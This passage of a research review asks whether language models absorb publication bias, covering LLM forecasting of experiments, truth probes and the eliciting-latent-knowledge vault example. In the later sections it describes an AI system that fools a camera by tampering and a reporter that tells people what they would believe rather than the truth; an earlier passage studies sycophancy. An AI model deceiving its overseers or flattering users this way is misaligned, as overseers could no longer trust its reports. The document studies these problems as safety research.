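| Significant in the simulation | 5 | 1 |
| Not significant in the simulation | 2 | 3 |

The model was right about eight of the 11 studies. Someone who predicted that every study would replicate would have been right about seven, but with an F1 score of 78%, slightly higher than the model's. F1 does not count correct predictions of failure, so it is a poor measure for this question.

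Several of the other simulations had perfect precision, meaning that no finding that failed to replicate in people came out significant. But some of them produced very few significant results at all. At its lowest temperature, Llama 3 8B reproduced only about one in eight of the findings that had replicated. A simulation that nearly always returns a null result will catch nearly every failure. The human results had also been public since 2018, so they may have been in the models' training data.

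Earlier successes had a similar limit. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's forecasts with those of 119 experts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89 and the experts' at 0.87. This correlation shows that GPT-4 could rank the effects, but alone it doesn't show whether the average forecast was too high.

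### Why realistic answers are not enough

A simulation can give lifelike answers and still be wrong about treatment effects. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested three small models on a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Given a participant's profile, a model predicted that person's climate beliefs, support for policies and willingness to act.

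The models' answers were nearly as close to the real ones as those of two regression methods, with an average error of about 25 percentage points compared with 23. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4.4 for the regressions, which had the advantage of learning from human data in the same experiment. More importantly, the models' accuracy in predicting answers was barely correlated with their accuracy in estimating effects across countries (a correlation of 0.10).

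Making the models' answers more realistic could make their estimates of effects less accurate. Li and Ji chose a prompt that gave the models examples from similar people because it produced the most realistic answers in the control group, but it increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine cases. For one model's predictions of climate action, the error grew from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

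The models also predicted a closer link between beliefs and actions than the human participants showed. The correlation was 0.11 among the participants, 0.39 in one model's basic simulation, and 0.75 when that model was given a prompt based on a psychological theory. When Li and Ji rewrote an intervention to argue for the opposite conclusion, its predicted effects on beliefs usually fell, but its predicted effects on action changed inconsistently. A model with this weakness would miss a common kind of null result, in which people accept a message but don't act on it. The three models were cheap and newer systems have overtaken them, so the size of these errors may not carry over to current models.

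Hullman and colleagues make a more general objection. Researchers often show that a model matches human results in some studies and then trust it in others where no human data exist. However many matches they find, the model could still be systematically wrong in the new setting. It may, for example, have memorised the studies they used for the check.

Hullman and colleagues favour statistical calibration, which combines many model predictions with a smaller set of human results. In its simplest form, the estimate of an average is

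$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat f(\tilde X_i)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i-\hat f(X_i)\right)$$

The first term averages the model's predictions $\hat f$ over $N$ cases. The second corrects that average by the mean gap between the human results $Y_i$ and the predictions in $n$ cases for which researchers have both. Even if the model is biased, the estimate will be right on average, provided the $n$ cases are representative.

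The same arithmetic could correct forecasts of experiments. Suppose a model forecasts an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations across 1,000 registered studies. Researchers then obtain the results of 50 randomly chosen studies, which average 0.12 below the forecasts for those studies, so the corrected average for all 1,000 is 0.18. If the researchers checked only published studies, the gap would probably be smaller and the corrected estimate still too high. To calibrate the forecasts, they therefore need to recover a fair sample of the unpublished results.

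### Weighing biological evidence

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests how models use results they are given, whereas forecasting from a research plan tests what a model learned in training. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains 96,000 hypotheses about how drugs change the activity of genes in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. A model is given up to 16 results from related experiments and estimates the probability that a further experiment, whose result is withheld, supports the hypothesis.

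Claude Opus 5 had an AUROC of 0.752 and GPT-5.6-Sol 0.737, so both tended to rank likely hypotheses above unlikely ones. But neither had a significantly better Brier score than guessing 50% every time. Their probabilities were generally too low.

The low probabilities may partly reflect how Igoe and colleagues built the benchmark. They selected hypotheses so that half were supported, but in the original data only about 9% of the drug measurements were significant, and only 9.7% of the gene and cell combinations showed that the cells needed the gene. If a model starts from the 9.7% rate and gets evidence that is five times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, it should give the hypothesis a probability of 35%. With the benchmark's 50% rate, the same evidence would give 83%. A model could therefore lose points by starting from the low rate at which such hypotheses are supported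 in the original data.

When Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from 50%, calibration improved modestly but the ranking got worse, so the unfamiliar success rate explains only part of the problem.

Igoe and colleagues got a larger improvement by training versions of Qwen3, an open model, to give accurate probabilities on these tasks. The version that did best on both measures reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820. When they trained similar versions on two of the three subjects and tested them on the third, the models kept a sensible overall level of confidence but lost much of their ability to rank hypotheses by how likely they were to hold. Their overall confidence may have transferred so well because every subject had the same 50% success rate.

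The models also changed their answers too much in response to new evidence. When the untrained Qwen3 answered without reasoning first, its changes were about eight times too large, although random variation in its answers inflates that figure. Taking selectively published results at face value would also produce overreaction, but it can't fully explain these changes, because the drug and gene datasets include null measurements as well as positive ones. In the drug data, 88% of the results shown to the models were inconclusive.

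The genetic evidence differs because it comes from a catalogue of published associations, nearly all of them significant. A careful reader would attribute a lack of negative results there to the catalogue. EDB-Bio doesn't test whether models do this. Igoe and colleagues suggest that later work could examine how models respond to missing detail, conflicts of interest and authors' institutions.

To test whether a model gives less weight to results from selective sources, researchers could show it the same results with different descriptions of how they were selected for publication. In the earlier example, a positive result multiplies the odds that a treatment works by 16 if journals publish everything, but by only 1.93 if they publish 5% of null results. A model that allowed for selection would respond much less strongly in the second case. The test would be harder, and closer to real reading,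 if the model had to recognise the selective source from its name or from the kinds of results it publishes.

### Does AI amplify the literature's optimism?

Chauhan argues that AI systems that search the literature, propose hypotheses and review their own work will amplify publication bias. Chauhan starts from the null result gap, the difference between how often published hypotheses appear successful and how often they hold up. Chauhan gives a gap of 0.56 for psychology and rough estimates of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

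Chauhan then gives each stage of an automated research system a multiplier. Searching tends to find papers that support a hypothesis (1.4), writing turns mixed evidence into a tidy story (1.3), and automated review rewards confident claims (1.2). The product of the three multipliers is about 2.18, and multiplying it by psychology's gap gives 1.22. A difference between two shares can't exceed 1, so Chauhan describes the result as an index of how strongly a system may favour positive evidence.

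Chauhan chose these multipliers by judgement, drawing on related research, and describes them as first-order estimates. The search multiplier is based partly on Franco and colleagues' finding that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. But that selection happens before an AI system searches, and it already contributes to the gap that the multiplier is supposed to enlarge.

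Chauhan's conclusion holds with smaller multipliers, since 1.1 at every stage still gives a product of 1.33. But the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, which rules out any stage that corrects for the bias. If automated review halved the excess weight on positive evidence, the product would be 1.4 × 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.91, and the system as a whole would slightly reduce the bias, so whether real systems amplify it has to be measured.

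The null result gap also measures a set of documents, not the beliefs of a model trained on them. A comparable figure for a model would be the average probability it assigns to published findings being true, minus the share that hold up. In the table of imaginary forecasters, that figure is 0.56 for the reader who takes the literature at face value and zero for the one who doubts everything equally. A researcher would still need to check how the model ranks the findings to tell general doubt from knowledge of particular findings.

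### Forecasting every registered trial

Lee proposes a test that could measure both. Several models would estimate the probability of success for each of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from a public registry, given only what researchers knew at the start of the trial. Lee expects models to overestimate the chance of success for trials that failed.

The test would need to use trials that report after the models' cutoffs, as in Vivalt's study, because the results of completed trials may be in the training data. High probabilities for failed trials don't show bias by themselves. If a model gives ten trials a 40% chance each and four succeed, it is perfectly calibrated, even though it gave all six failures a 40% chance. The test should therefore compare the average probability with the success rate across all the trials, including unpublished ones.

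About 61% of the antidepressant trials in the US registry were positive, compared with 93% of the published reports. On a new set of trials with the same rates, a model with unbiased beliefs would give a positive result an average probability of about 61%, and one that took its beliefs from the published record would give it closer to 93%.

An average forecast that was too high could still have other causes, such as the hopeful language of research plans. Lee suggests comparing medical fields to see whether models' errors are larger where publication bias is stronger. Fields also differ in how hard their trials are to predict, so the comparison should use the average overestimate and not the total error. Lee also proposes showing models related trials before they forecast. If the forecasts get worse when models see only the successes, and improve when the failures are added, the models were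 probably treating the successes as a fair sample.

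## Do models encode truth separately from what is widely written?

Forecasting tests score what a model writes, so they would miss a better estimate that exists only in its activations. Researchers look for such estimates with probes.

### How a probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers start with statements they already know to be true or false. They run each one through the model and record the activations at its last token in one layer, which form a list $x$ of several thousand numbers. The simplest kind of probe turns that list into a probability:

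$$p(\text{true}\mid x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities fit the known answers, without changing the language model. A simpler method sets $w$ to the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. Researchers call $w$ a "truth direction" because moving the activations along it raises the probe's probability that the statement is true.

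*LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Each question has one correct answer and one incorrect answer, usually a mistake the model made. The researchers train a probe on each layer, choose the probe that does best on a second set of questions, and report its results on a third.

A probe has thousands of numbers to work with, so it might find a truth direction even if the model hasn't learned one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, with random ones. Four kinds of probe then had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, close to guessing, on statements about which class an animal belongs to. With the real weights, all four scored 1.0, so the probes were reading something the model had learned.

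### Truth and consensus agree on most test items

What the model had learned is less clear. "Paris is in France" is true, appears in many documents, and is accepted by geographers, so a probe could separate it from "Paris is in Japan" by detecting any of those three properties. In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy networks, "true" meant the most frequent answer.

Suppose a test has 1,000 claims, and the corpus consensus is right about 950 of them. A probe that tracks only the consensus will be 95% accurate, and so will a probe that tracks the truth but makes random errors on 5% of claims. On the 50 claims where the consensus is wrong, the first probe is always wrong, while the second is still right about 95% of the time. Only claims where the consensus is wrong can show which property a probe tracks.

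| Statement | True? | Likely wording? | Widely accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Paris is not in France" | No | Yes | No |
| A published finding that is false, before anyone has shown it | No | Yes | Yes |
| The denial of that finding | Yes | No | No |

The second row separates truth from likely wording. Publication bias is about the last two rows.

### Finding truth without labels

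Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method that would work where people can't supply reliable labels. They used a logical property of truth, which is that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-or-no question, they made one text that answered "yes" and another that answered "no". They subtracted the average activations of each group, so that the probe could not simply detect the word "yes". Then they trained it to minimise

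$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities it gives to the two texts. The first term makes them add up to one. The second pushes one of them towards zero, since a probe could otherwise satisfy the first by always answering 0.5.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed high, at 83.8%. The unusual format may have caused this drop, though, because correctly answered questions affected the model similarly.

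The corpus consensus also satisfies the logical rule. If most papers report that a drug works, they also contradict the claim that it doesn't. A probe that tracks the published record might assign 0.95 to "yes" and 0.05 to "no", for a loss of 0.0025. A probe that tracks an unbiased belief of 0.6 assigns 0.4 to "no", for a loss of 0.16. The method therefore favours the overconfident answer, because its second term penalises uncertainty even when it is justified.

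The loss is also the same for a truth direction and its exact opposite. In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever of the two gave more accurate answers, although they describe a way to choose without labelled data.

### Ruling out merely likely text

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, checked whether a truth probe could just be detecting text to which the model assigns high probability. They collected 10,000 passages that made no factual claim, each ending with either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. They trained probes to tell the two kinds of ending apart, then tested those probes on true and false statements.

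The probes did well where true statements were also probable, as with "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'", but did worse than chance on some sets where truth and probability conflicted. For example, a model given "The city of Paris is not in" predicts "France" as the most likely country to come next, which would make the sentence false. Among negated translations such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", the correlation between truth and probability was −0.89. Probes trained on true and false statements could handle such cases, so they must have been detecting something other than the probability of the text.

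Marks and Tegmark also changed the activations to test whether the model used this information. They added the truth direction to the activations for false translations and asked the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to label each statement. With their best direction, this moved the model's answers 85% of the way to those it gave for true statements. Subtracting the direction from the activations for true statements moved the answers 97% of the way to those for false ones. A direction from the likely-text passages moved the answers 70% and 54% of the way in the same tests, although it was poor at classifying statements.

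The control rules out likely wording as an explanation, but not consensus. The two differ because a sentence can be probable text even if nobody believes it, as with "Paris is not in France." Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from what is widely believed, or from what educated people believe, because they used simple, uncontroversial statements.

### Models that err on cue

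In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give wrong answers on cue, so that their output would differ from the truth. They finetuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. The training rewarded correct answers when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and a particular mistake when it contained "Bob". In addition problems, the mistake was to accept a sum if its first digit was one too high. When the question was whether a city had more than 30,000 people, the mistake was to answer yes if the city was in one of the ten most populous countries.

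The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. A probe that had learned to read the model's coming answer would repeat Bob's mistakes, and one that had learned to read the correct answer would not. In the middle layers, the probes usually gave the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues measured success by the share of a gap that each probe recovered:

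$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{AUROC}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers and tested on Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best method then scored 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the gap between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

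Probes on later layers sometimes repeated the model's wrong answer instead. On Alice's prompts, the model is about to write the correct answer, so the training labels can't determine whether a probe learns to predict the correct answer or the model's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer whose probe performs nearly as well as the best one.

Burns and colleagues' method was less successful here. In the harder test, it recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers fitted it to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they fitted it to all the questions. The method does without labels so that it can use unlabelled questions, but using them made the results worse.

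Publication bias is a harder problem than Bob's mistakes. These models had learned the right answers, both in their original training and from Alice's examples, before anyone looked for them. The name "Bob" also marked exactly where the output would go wrong. If a model's training data covers a drug only through journals that leave out null results, the model may never have been given the right answer. The nearest equivalent of Alice would be a source that publishes every result, such as a trial registry, but many treatments have no such source.

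Mallen and colleagues also knew the correct answers and used them as labels for the probes. A researcher who took labels for medical claims from the published literature would train a probe to predict the literature.

### Does one direction mark truth everywhere?

Probes would be more useful on disputed claims if researchers could train them on settled ones. That would work only if a model encodes truth in much the same way for both kinds of claim.

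A basic test of a truth probe is whether it still works on negated statements. Bao and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Denver is in the United States" and tested them on versions containing "not". The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B. They worked on four topics for Llama 3.1 8B, five for Llama 3.1 70B, and all six for the instruction-tuned 70B model. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient threshold because random guessing scores about 0.5.

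Marks and Tegmark found a similar change with model size. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false statements of the form "x is larger than y" was the opposite of the one for "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions were aligned. Larger models therefore seem to encode truth more generally, at least for simple statements.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual questions and in later layers for reasoning questions. Instructing a model to judge correctness also changed the directions and how well they carried over to new tasks.

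In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked on the others, but they failed on sycophancy, where the model abandons its answer to please the user. The researchers asked the model a science or maths question, then asked again with a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. Probes trained on ordinary statements could barely distinguish cases in which the model gave in from cases in which it kept its answer, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

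A probe trained on all the kinds of data worked on all of them, including sycophancy. So a general direction existed, but training on ordinary facts was not enough to find it. Sycophancy resembles the problem of consensus because in both, an outside opinion pulls the answer away from the model's own. If the resemblance holds, a probe trained on capital cities could fail on drug trials even in a model that encodes the truth about both.

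The general direction also may not affect what the model writes. When Ying and colleagues pushed a model's activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers, but pushing them along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, an encoding is not a belief unless the model uses it to produce its output.

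### Probes do worse on unfamiliar wording

A model's encoding of truth can also depend on how a claim is phrased. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took true and false statements from four datasets and changed their form but not their meaning, by adding typing errors, translating them into French and Spanish, or reordering the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They then trained and tested new probes on the altered text, so any drop in performance reflected the model's activations rather than a probe's difficulty with unfamiliar text.

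On simple statements, truth probes of Llama 3.1 8B started with AUROCs of at least 0.96. Their scores fell as the text became less probable under the model, which was how Haller and colleagues measured unfamiliarity. The same happened to varying degrees across ten models, with the steepest fall in the largest, which has 70 billion parameters. Scores fell about as fast on questions that the model could answer correctly in their original form. Translation also lowered the scores, even though it didn't make the text less probable.

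Negation had no such effect. A probe trained on negated statements still easily separated the true ones from the false ones. This fits with Bao and colleagues' findings if weaker models encode the truth of negated statements, but along a different direction.

These results make a probe's failure harder to interpret. A sentence reporting that a treatment had no effect may be unlike anything in a selective record. If a probe gave the wrong answer for it, the model might hold a biased belief, or the probe might be unreliable on such sentences. The results don't show that models treat familiar claims as true, since both the true and the false statements became unfamiliar. Many of the alterations were also artificial, and ordinary rewording may affect probes less.

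One of the four datasets, TruthfulQA, asks about common misconceptions, so its correct answers differ from what many people believe. Probes could separate right answers from wrong ones on this dataset well above chance. But experts have corrected many popular misconceptions in print, so a model can learn the right answers from those corrections. When the written record is selective, the experts may be wrong too.

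### What one model's activations reveal about another's errors

Probes can also predict whether a model will answer a question correctly before it answers. The probe may be detecting a signal of the limits of the model's own knowledge, or it may only be detecting that the question is hard. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) tested this by predicting one model's success from another model's activations.

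The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. On the full sets, probes usually predicted a model's success about as well from another model's activations as from its own. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. A probe could therefore predict whether Qwen would succeed by predicting whether Llama would.

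Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had a small but consistent advantage, closing about 5% of the gap to a perfect score. When they added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, the largest advantage in AUROC was 0.034 averaged over layers and 0.081 at the best layer. There was no such advantage on maths problems. The advantage on factual questions grew from the early-to-middle layers onwards, and they suggest that it reflects whether a particular model can recall a particular fact.

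The consensus in the title is agreement among models about which questions they can answer, not agreement in the literature. A model could recall a published claim perfectly and have no information about whether it is true. Models trained on the same selective record would also tend to share its errors, so disagreements between them would reveal few of those errors. But the same method can be used to test whether models encode truth separately from what is widely written. The researchers restricted the test to cases where the competing explanations made different predictions, and most of a probe's apparent success disappeared.

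### Correctness or the model's own opinion

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, July 2026) applied that method to a different pair of explanations, that probes detect whether an answer is correct or that they detect the model's judgement of it. Correctness and the model's judgement usually agree, so Lu looked for cases where they didn't.

Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered each question eight times. The questions were maths problems and questions about film actors. For each question with both right and wrong answers, Lu chose one of each and asked the model whether it believed that answer was correct. He kept pairs where the model was confident in both judgements and sorted the answers into four groups:

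| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

An ordinary test mostly compares groups A and D. With $\mu$ for the average activations in a group, the direction from D to A is the sum of two others:

$$\mu_A-\mu_D=\underbrace{\tfrac12\left[(\mu_A-\mu_C)+(\mu_B-\mu_D)\right]}_{\text{correctness}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\left[(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\mu_C-\mu_D)\right]}_{\text{opinion}}$$

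Groups B and C distinguish a probe that tracks correctness, which should score B higher, from one that tracks the model's opinion, which should score C higher.

Lu first built a probe from correctness labels, without using the model's opinions. He fitted it to the maths problems and tested it on the film questions, then did the reverse. In all eight tests, the probe tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that the model rejected, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87.

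Lu then tested the two directions separately. The opinion direction predicted the model's opinions in the other subject every time, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction had AUROCs of only 0.17 to 0.44 for predicting correctness, so it tended to rank incorrect answers above correct ones. The same difference appeared on TruthfulQA and on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and it remained when he controlled for the answers' length and probability.

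Groups B and C contain only cases that the model misjudged, and it may have had no information about the right answer in many of them. Lu also tested only simple directions, so a more complex encoding of correctness could exist. Even so, a probe trained on correct labels can measure the model's opinion instead. That may be good enough for someone who wants to know what the model believes, but if the belief were biased, the probe's output would be too.

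### A test on overturned findings

None of the experiments above used scientific findings that researchers once accepted and later overturned, although such findings would separate truth from consensus directly. As with forecasting, a test would need findings whose replications came out after the model's training data ended.

Suppose researchers collect 100 such findings, all published as successes, and 36 of them replicate. They could train a probe on a separate set of recent replications and use it to rank these 100. If the literature supports every finding equally, a probe that detects only the consensus should have an AUROC of about 0.5. Chance could produce values from about 0.38 to 0.62, so a weak signal could not be distinguished from chance. With 400 findings and the same replication rate, the range would narrow to roughly 0.44 to 0.56.

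A higher score could still come from features that any reader can see, such as a small sample or a result just past the threshold for significance. Findings with more support in the literature may also be more likely to replicate. The researchers should compare findings with similar support and check whether another model's activations predict the replications equally well, as Ashuach and colleagues did. They should also prompt the model for the probability that each finding will replicate. If the probe does no better than those answers, it has not found any information missing from them.

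## Why might a model that holds the right belief still report the consensus?

A model can use a fact in its predictions without being able to state it. For example, a model might predict the reports a particular referee writes for a journal. Its predictions will improve if it encodes what the referee privately thinks of each paper, since that explains the mixture of praise and complaint. But its developers can check only the words of the reports, so training corrects only its predictions of those words. To describe the referee's private opinion, the model would also have to turn the encoding into a sentence about it, and predicting reports doesn't train it to do that.

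Developers can train a model to report its beliefs on questions whose answers they can check. On other questions, they have to hope that the model does the same. It may instead have learned to give whatever answer its trainers would find believable.

### A vault, a camera and two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an example in which an imaginary AI system guards a diamond. A predictor takes in the first part of a camera's video and a proposed sequence of actions, then predicts the rest of the video. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to a human judge. Some of those actions protect the diamond, but others let a thief swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good. To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor has to represent the tampering internally,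 even though the video doesn't reveal it.

The developers could add a second output, called the reporter, that uses the predictor's computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's state into human terms, so it answers "no" if the predictor represents the diamond as being in a robber's bag. A human simulator answers with whatever a person would conclude from the video. Both have the same training loss because they give the same answer in every case that people can judge correctly, and they differ only when the tampering would fool people.

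Any mistakes in the labels favour the simulator, because it copies them. Suppose people label 1,000 questions and get 20 wrong, and each reporter gives its answer a probability of 95%. On each mislabelled question, the translator's loss is 4.3 bits and the simulator's is 0.07. Averaged over all 1,000 questions, the simulator's loss is about 0.085 bits lower, so training would push towards the simulator.

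Christiano and colleagues also consider better labels. A person could operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera and then label the result truthfully. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get some of these cases wrong. But a reporter could instead make the best inference that human knowledge allows, checking the video for every trick people have thought of. It would match the operator's labels and still miss a trick that only the predictor can detect. AI assistants could teach the operator more, but a gap could remain because a predictor may learn some regularities from data far more easily than anyone can explain them.

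These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, and they say it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would produce.

### The literature as a camera

The same argument applies to a text predictor if published articles take the place of the video.

| In the vault | In the scientific record |
|---|---|
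| The camera's video | Published articles |
| Tampering with the camera | Selective publication |
| Whether the diamond is in the room | Whether the treatment works |
| A viewer who trusts the video | A reader who takes the literature at face value |
| A viewer who checks for every known trick | A well-read sceptic |

In the earlier example, a treatment has three published studies, all positive, in a field whose journals print every positive result and 5% of nulls. Suppose the training documents also contain traces of seven more studies, in conference programmes, grant reports and lists of registration numbers, and the text predictor has put these together. A reporter that takes the published literature at face value would give a 99.98% chance that the treatment works. One that simulates a sceptic who knows the selection rule would give 88%. A direct translator would give 7%, because the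 seven unpublished studies must all have been nulls.

Training on settled questions can't distinguish these reporters, because all of them answer yes when asked whether penicillin kills bacteria. The simulated sceptic is also harder to detect than the simulated believer. Its answers are hedged, allow for publication bias and are usually more accurate than the literature's, so a person testing the model could easily mistake 88% for the model's own belief. A real sceptic who found the same traces would also arrive at 7%, so the simulated sceptic and the translator differ only where the predictor has used evidence that a human expert would have missed or failed to put together.

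A text predictor may be more likely than the vault's predictor to end up with a reporter that simulates human answers. The vault's reporter has to learn how a human viewer thinks, whereas a text predictor was trained to predict what people write. It can already produce the literature's view, but it would still have to learn to translate its internal estimate into words.

A model that repeats the consensus may not hold a better belief. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure of elicitation only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong and the model knows this. The clearest sign that it knows is that it correctly predicts the consequences of something it denies. For example, a model might give a large replication of a false finding a 10% chance of success but describe the finding as well established. If it gave the replication a 90% chance,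 it would hold the wrong belief, and no way of asking could elicit a better one.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In the vault example, the predictor receives the action sequence as an input. If it correctly predicts the video from a tampered camera, it must have registered the tampering. A text predictor gets no list of the studies that researchers ran. It can predict a journal's articles perfectly without any information about which treatments failed in unpublished work, so it may have no better belief to elicit.

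The literature is the easier case in other ways. Replications and registries sometimes reveal the truth, which gives trainers labels that differ from the published view. The model's concept of whether a treatment works also matches its users' concept. In Christiano and colleagues' hardest counterexample, the predictor's picture of the world doesn't include familiar things such as diamonds. That seems unlikely to be a problem when the fact in question is the share of patients who recovered.

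The researchers in the TESS data mostly just didn't write up their null results, and nobody arranged the literature to deceive its readers. Their choices biased the literature in a predictable direction, and statisticians can try to estimate that bias. The vault's system, by contrast, searches for actions that look good on camera, and a powerful enough search will find deceptive ones if they exist. The comparison would be closer if developers rewarded an AI system for producing research that gets published, because the system would then be searching for results that look good in print.

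### Asking directly

Asking a model a question may not elicit its belief if the model was trained only on documents. Such a model handles the question as the opening of a document, and the most likely continuation is what the document's author would have written. For example, "Does this drug work?" tends to lead to a summary of the published trials.

Chat models have had further training on human ratings, which may make them more or less likely to report what they believe. Raters who check answers against the literature will mark down a model that correctly doubts a published finding. Their ratings favour a simulator, just as the wrong labels on the vault's videos did.

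Smolin and Wilder found that the best models' stated probabilities fit their other responses, which gives some reason to trust direct answers. But those responses were also outputs, so a model that simulated the same sceptic in every answer would look just as consistent.

Comparing a model's direct answer with a probe's reading could reveal a difference between what the model says and what it believes. If the model said 88% and a probe that tracks its opinion gave 7%, the gap would need explaining. But truth probes often fail on unfamiliar material, so the probe would need testing on other disputed claims.

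### Two questions that should share an answer

A more demanding check asks for two forecasts, one for the next study that a journal publishes and one for the next study that anyone runs. In the three-study example, a belief of 0.88 gave forecasts of 0.93 and 0.71. The calculation also runs backwards. If the model gives $p$ as the chance that the next published study is positive and $c$ as the chance for the next conducted study, each answer implies a belief $b$ that the treatment works:

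$$b=\frac{p-0.513}{0.988-0.513}\qquad\qquad b=\frac{c-0.05}{0.8-0.05}$$

The two values of $b$ should match.

| Reporter | Next published study | Next conducted study | Implied beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores selection | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 and 1.00 |
| Gives the published forecast both times | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 and 1.17 |
| Simulates the sceptic | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.88 and 0.88 |
| Translates the predictor's belief | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.08 and 0.07 |

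The check catches the first two reporters, one of which would need a probability above 1. The sceptic and the translator both pass, apart from rounding, because the check tests only whether the answers fit a single belief, and that belief could be someone else's. Adding questions about replications, registries and future reviews would catch more careless reporters. But a good statistician who believed the 88% could answer all those questions consistently, and so could a model simulating one.

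A model could also fail the check because it read the question differently from the person who wrote it. The 0.93 is a forecast for the next study to be published, however many unpublished studies come before it. If the question were instead about the very next study researchers run, given that it is published, the right answer would be 0.98. Effective treatments produce publishable results more often, so publication would then be evidence that the treatment works.

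In a real literature, the examiner wouldn't know the error rates or the selection rule and would have to estimate them or ask the model for them too. Almost any pair of answers can look coherent if these can be chosen freely enough, so the check is most useful when a registry supplies some of them.

### Asking for a document without selection

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that people who can't extract a predictor's latent knowledge could instead choose its input carefully. Given part of a document, a good predictor infers which states of the world would most likely have produced that text, then predicts the rest. A user who wants to know whether a treatment works could give the model the opening of a trial registry's results page to complete. If the model has stored the facts separately from the journals' selection rules, its completions should match the success rate across all studies,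 including unpublished ones. The user could then learn what the model believes from an ordinary prediction, without relying on it to report its beliefs honestly.

A prompt can state only an observation. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a user can make a model assume that the camera shows a diamond, but not that the diamond is in the vault. Similarly, a user can supply text that looks like a registry page but can't make the model treat it as one. Suppose a treatment succeeds in 30% of all studies and 90% of published ones. If the model gives a 60% chance that the text comes from a registry and a 40% chance that it comes from a journal article about a registered trial, it should predict a positive result with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54. Including web addresses in the training documents would give the user a stronger cue, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that an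 address can be false or mislabelled.

The existence of a document is also evidence about the world. In one published example, a model is told that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. If it has little information about him, it may infer that he went home to his family. If it has information that he grew up there, an earthquake might be a better explanation. Similarly, a prompt containing the opening of a large replication study suggests that someone thought the original finding important or doubtful enough to test again. The model's forecast will take that into account, so it will answer a slightly different question from the one the user meant to ask.

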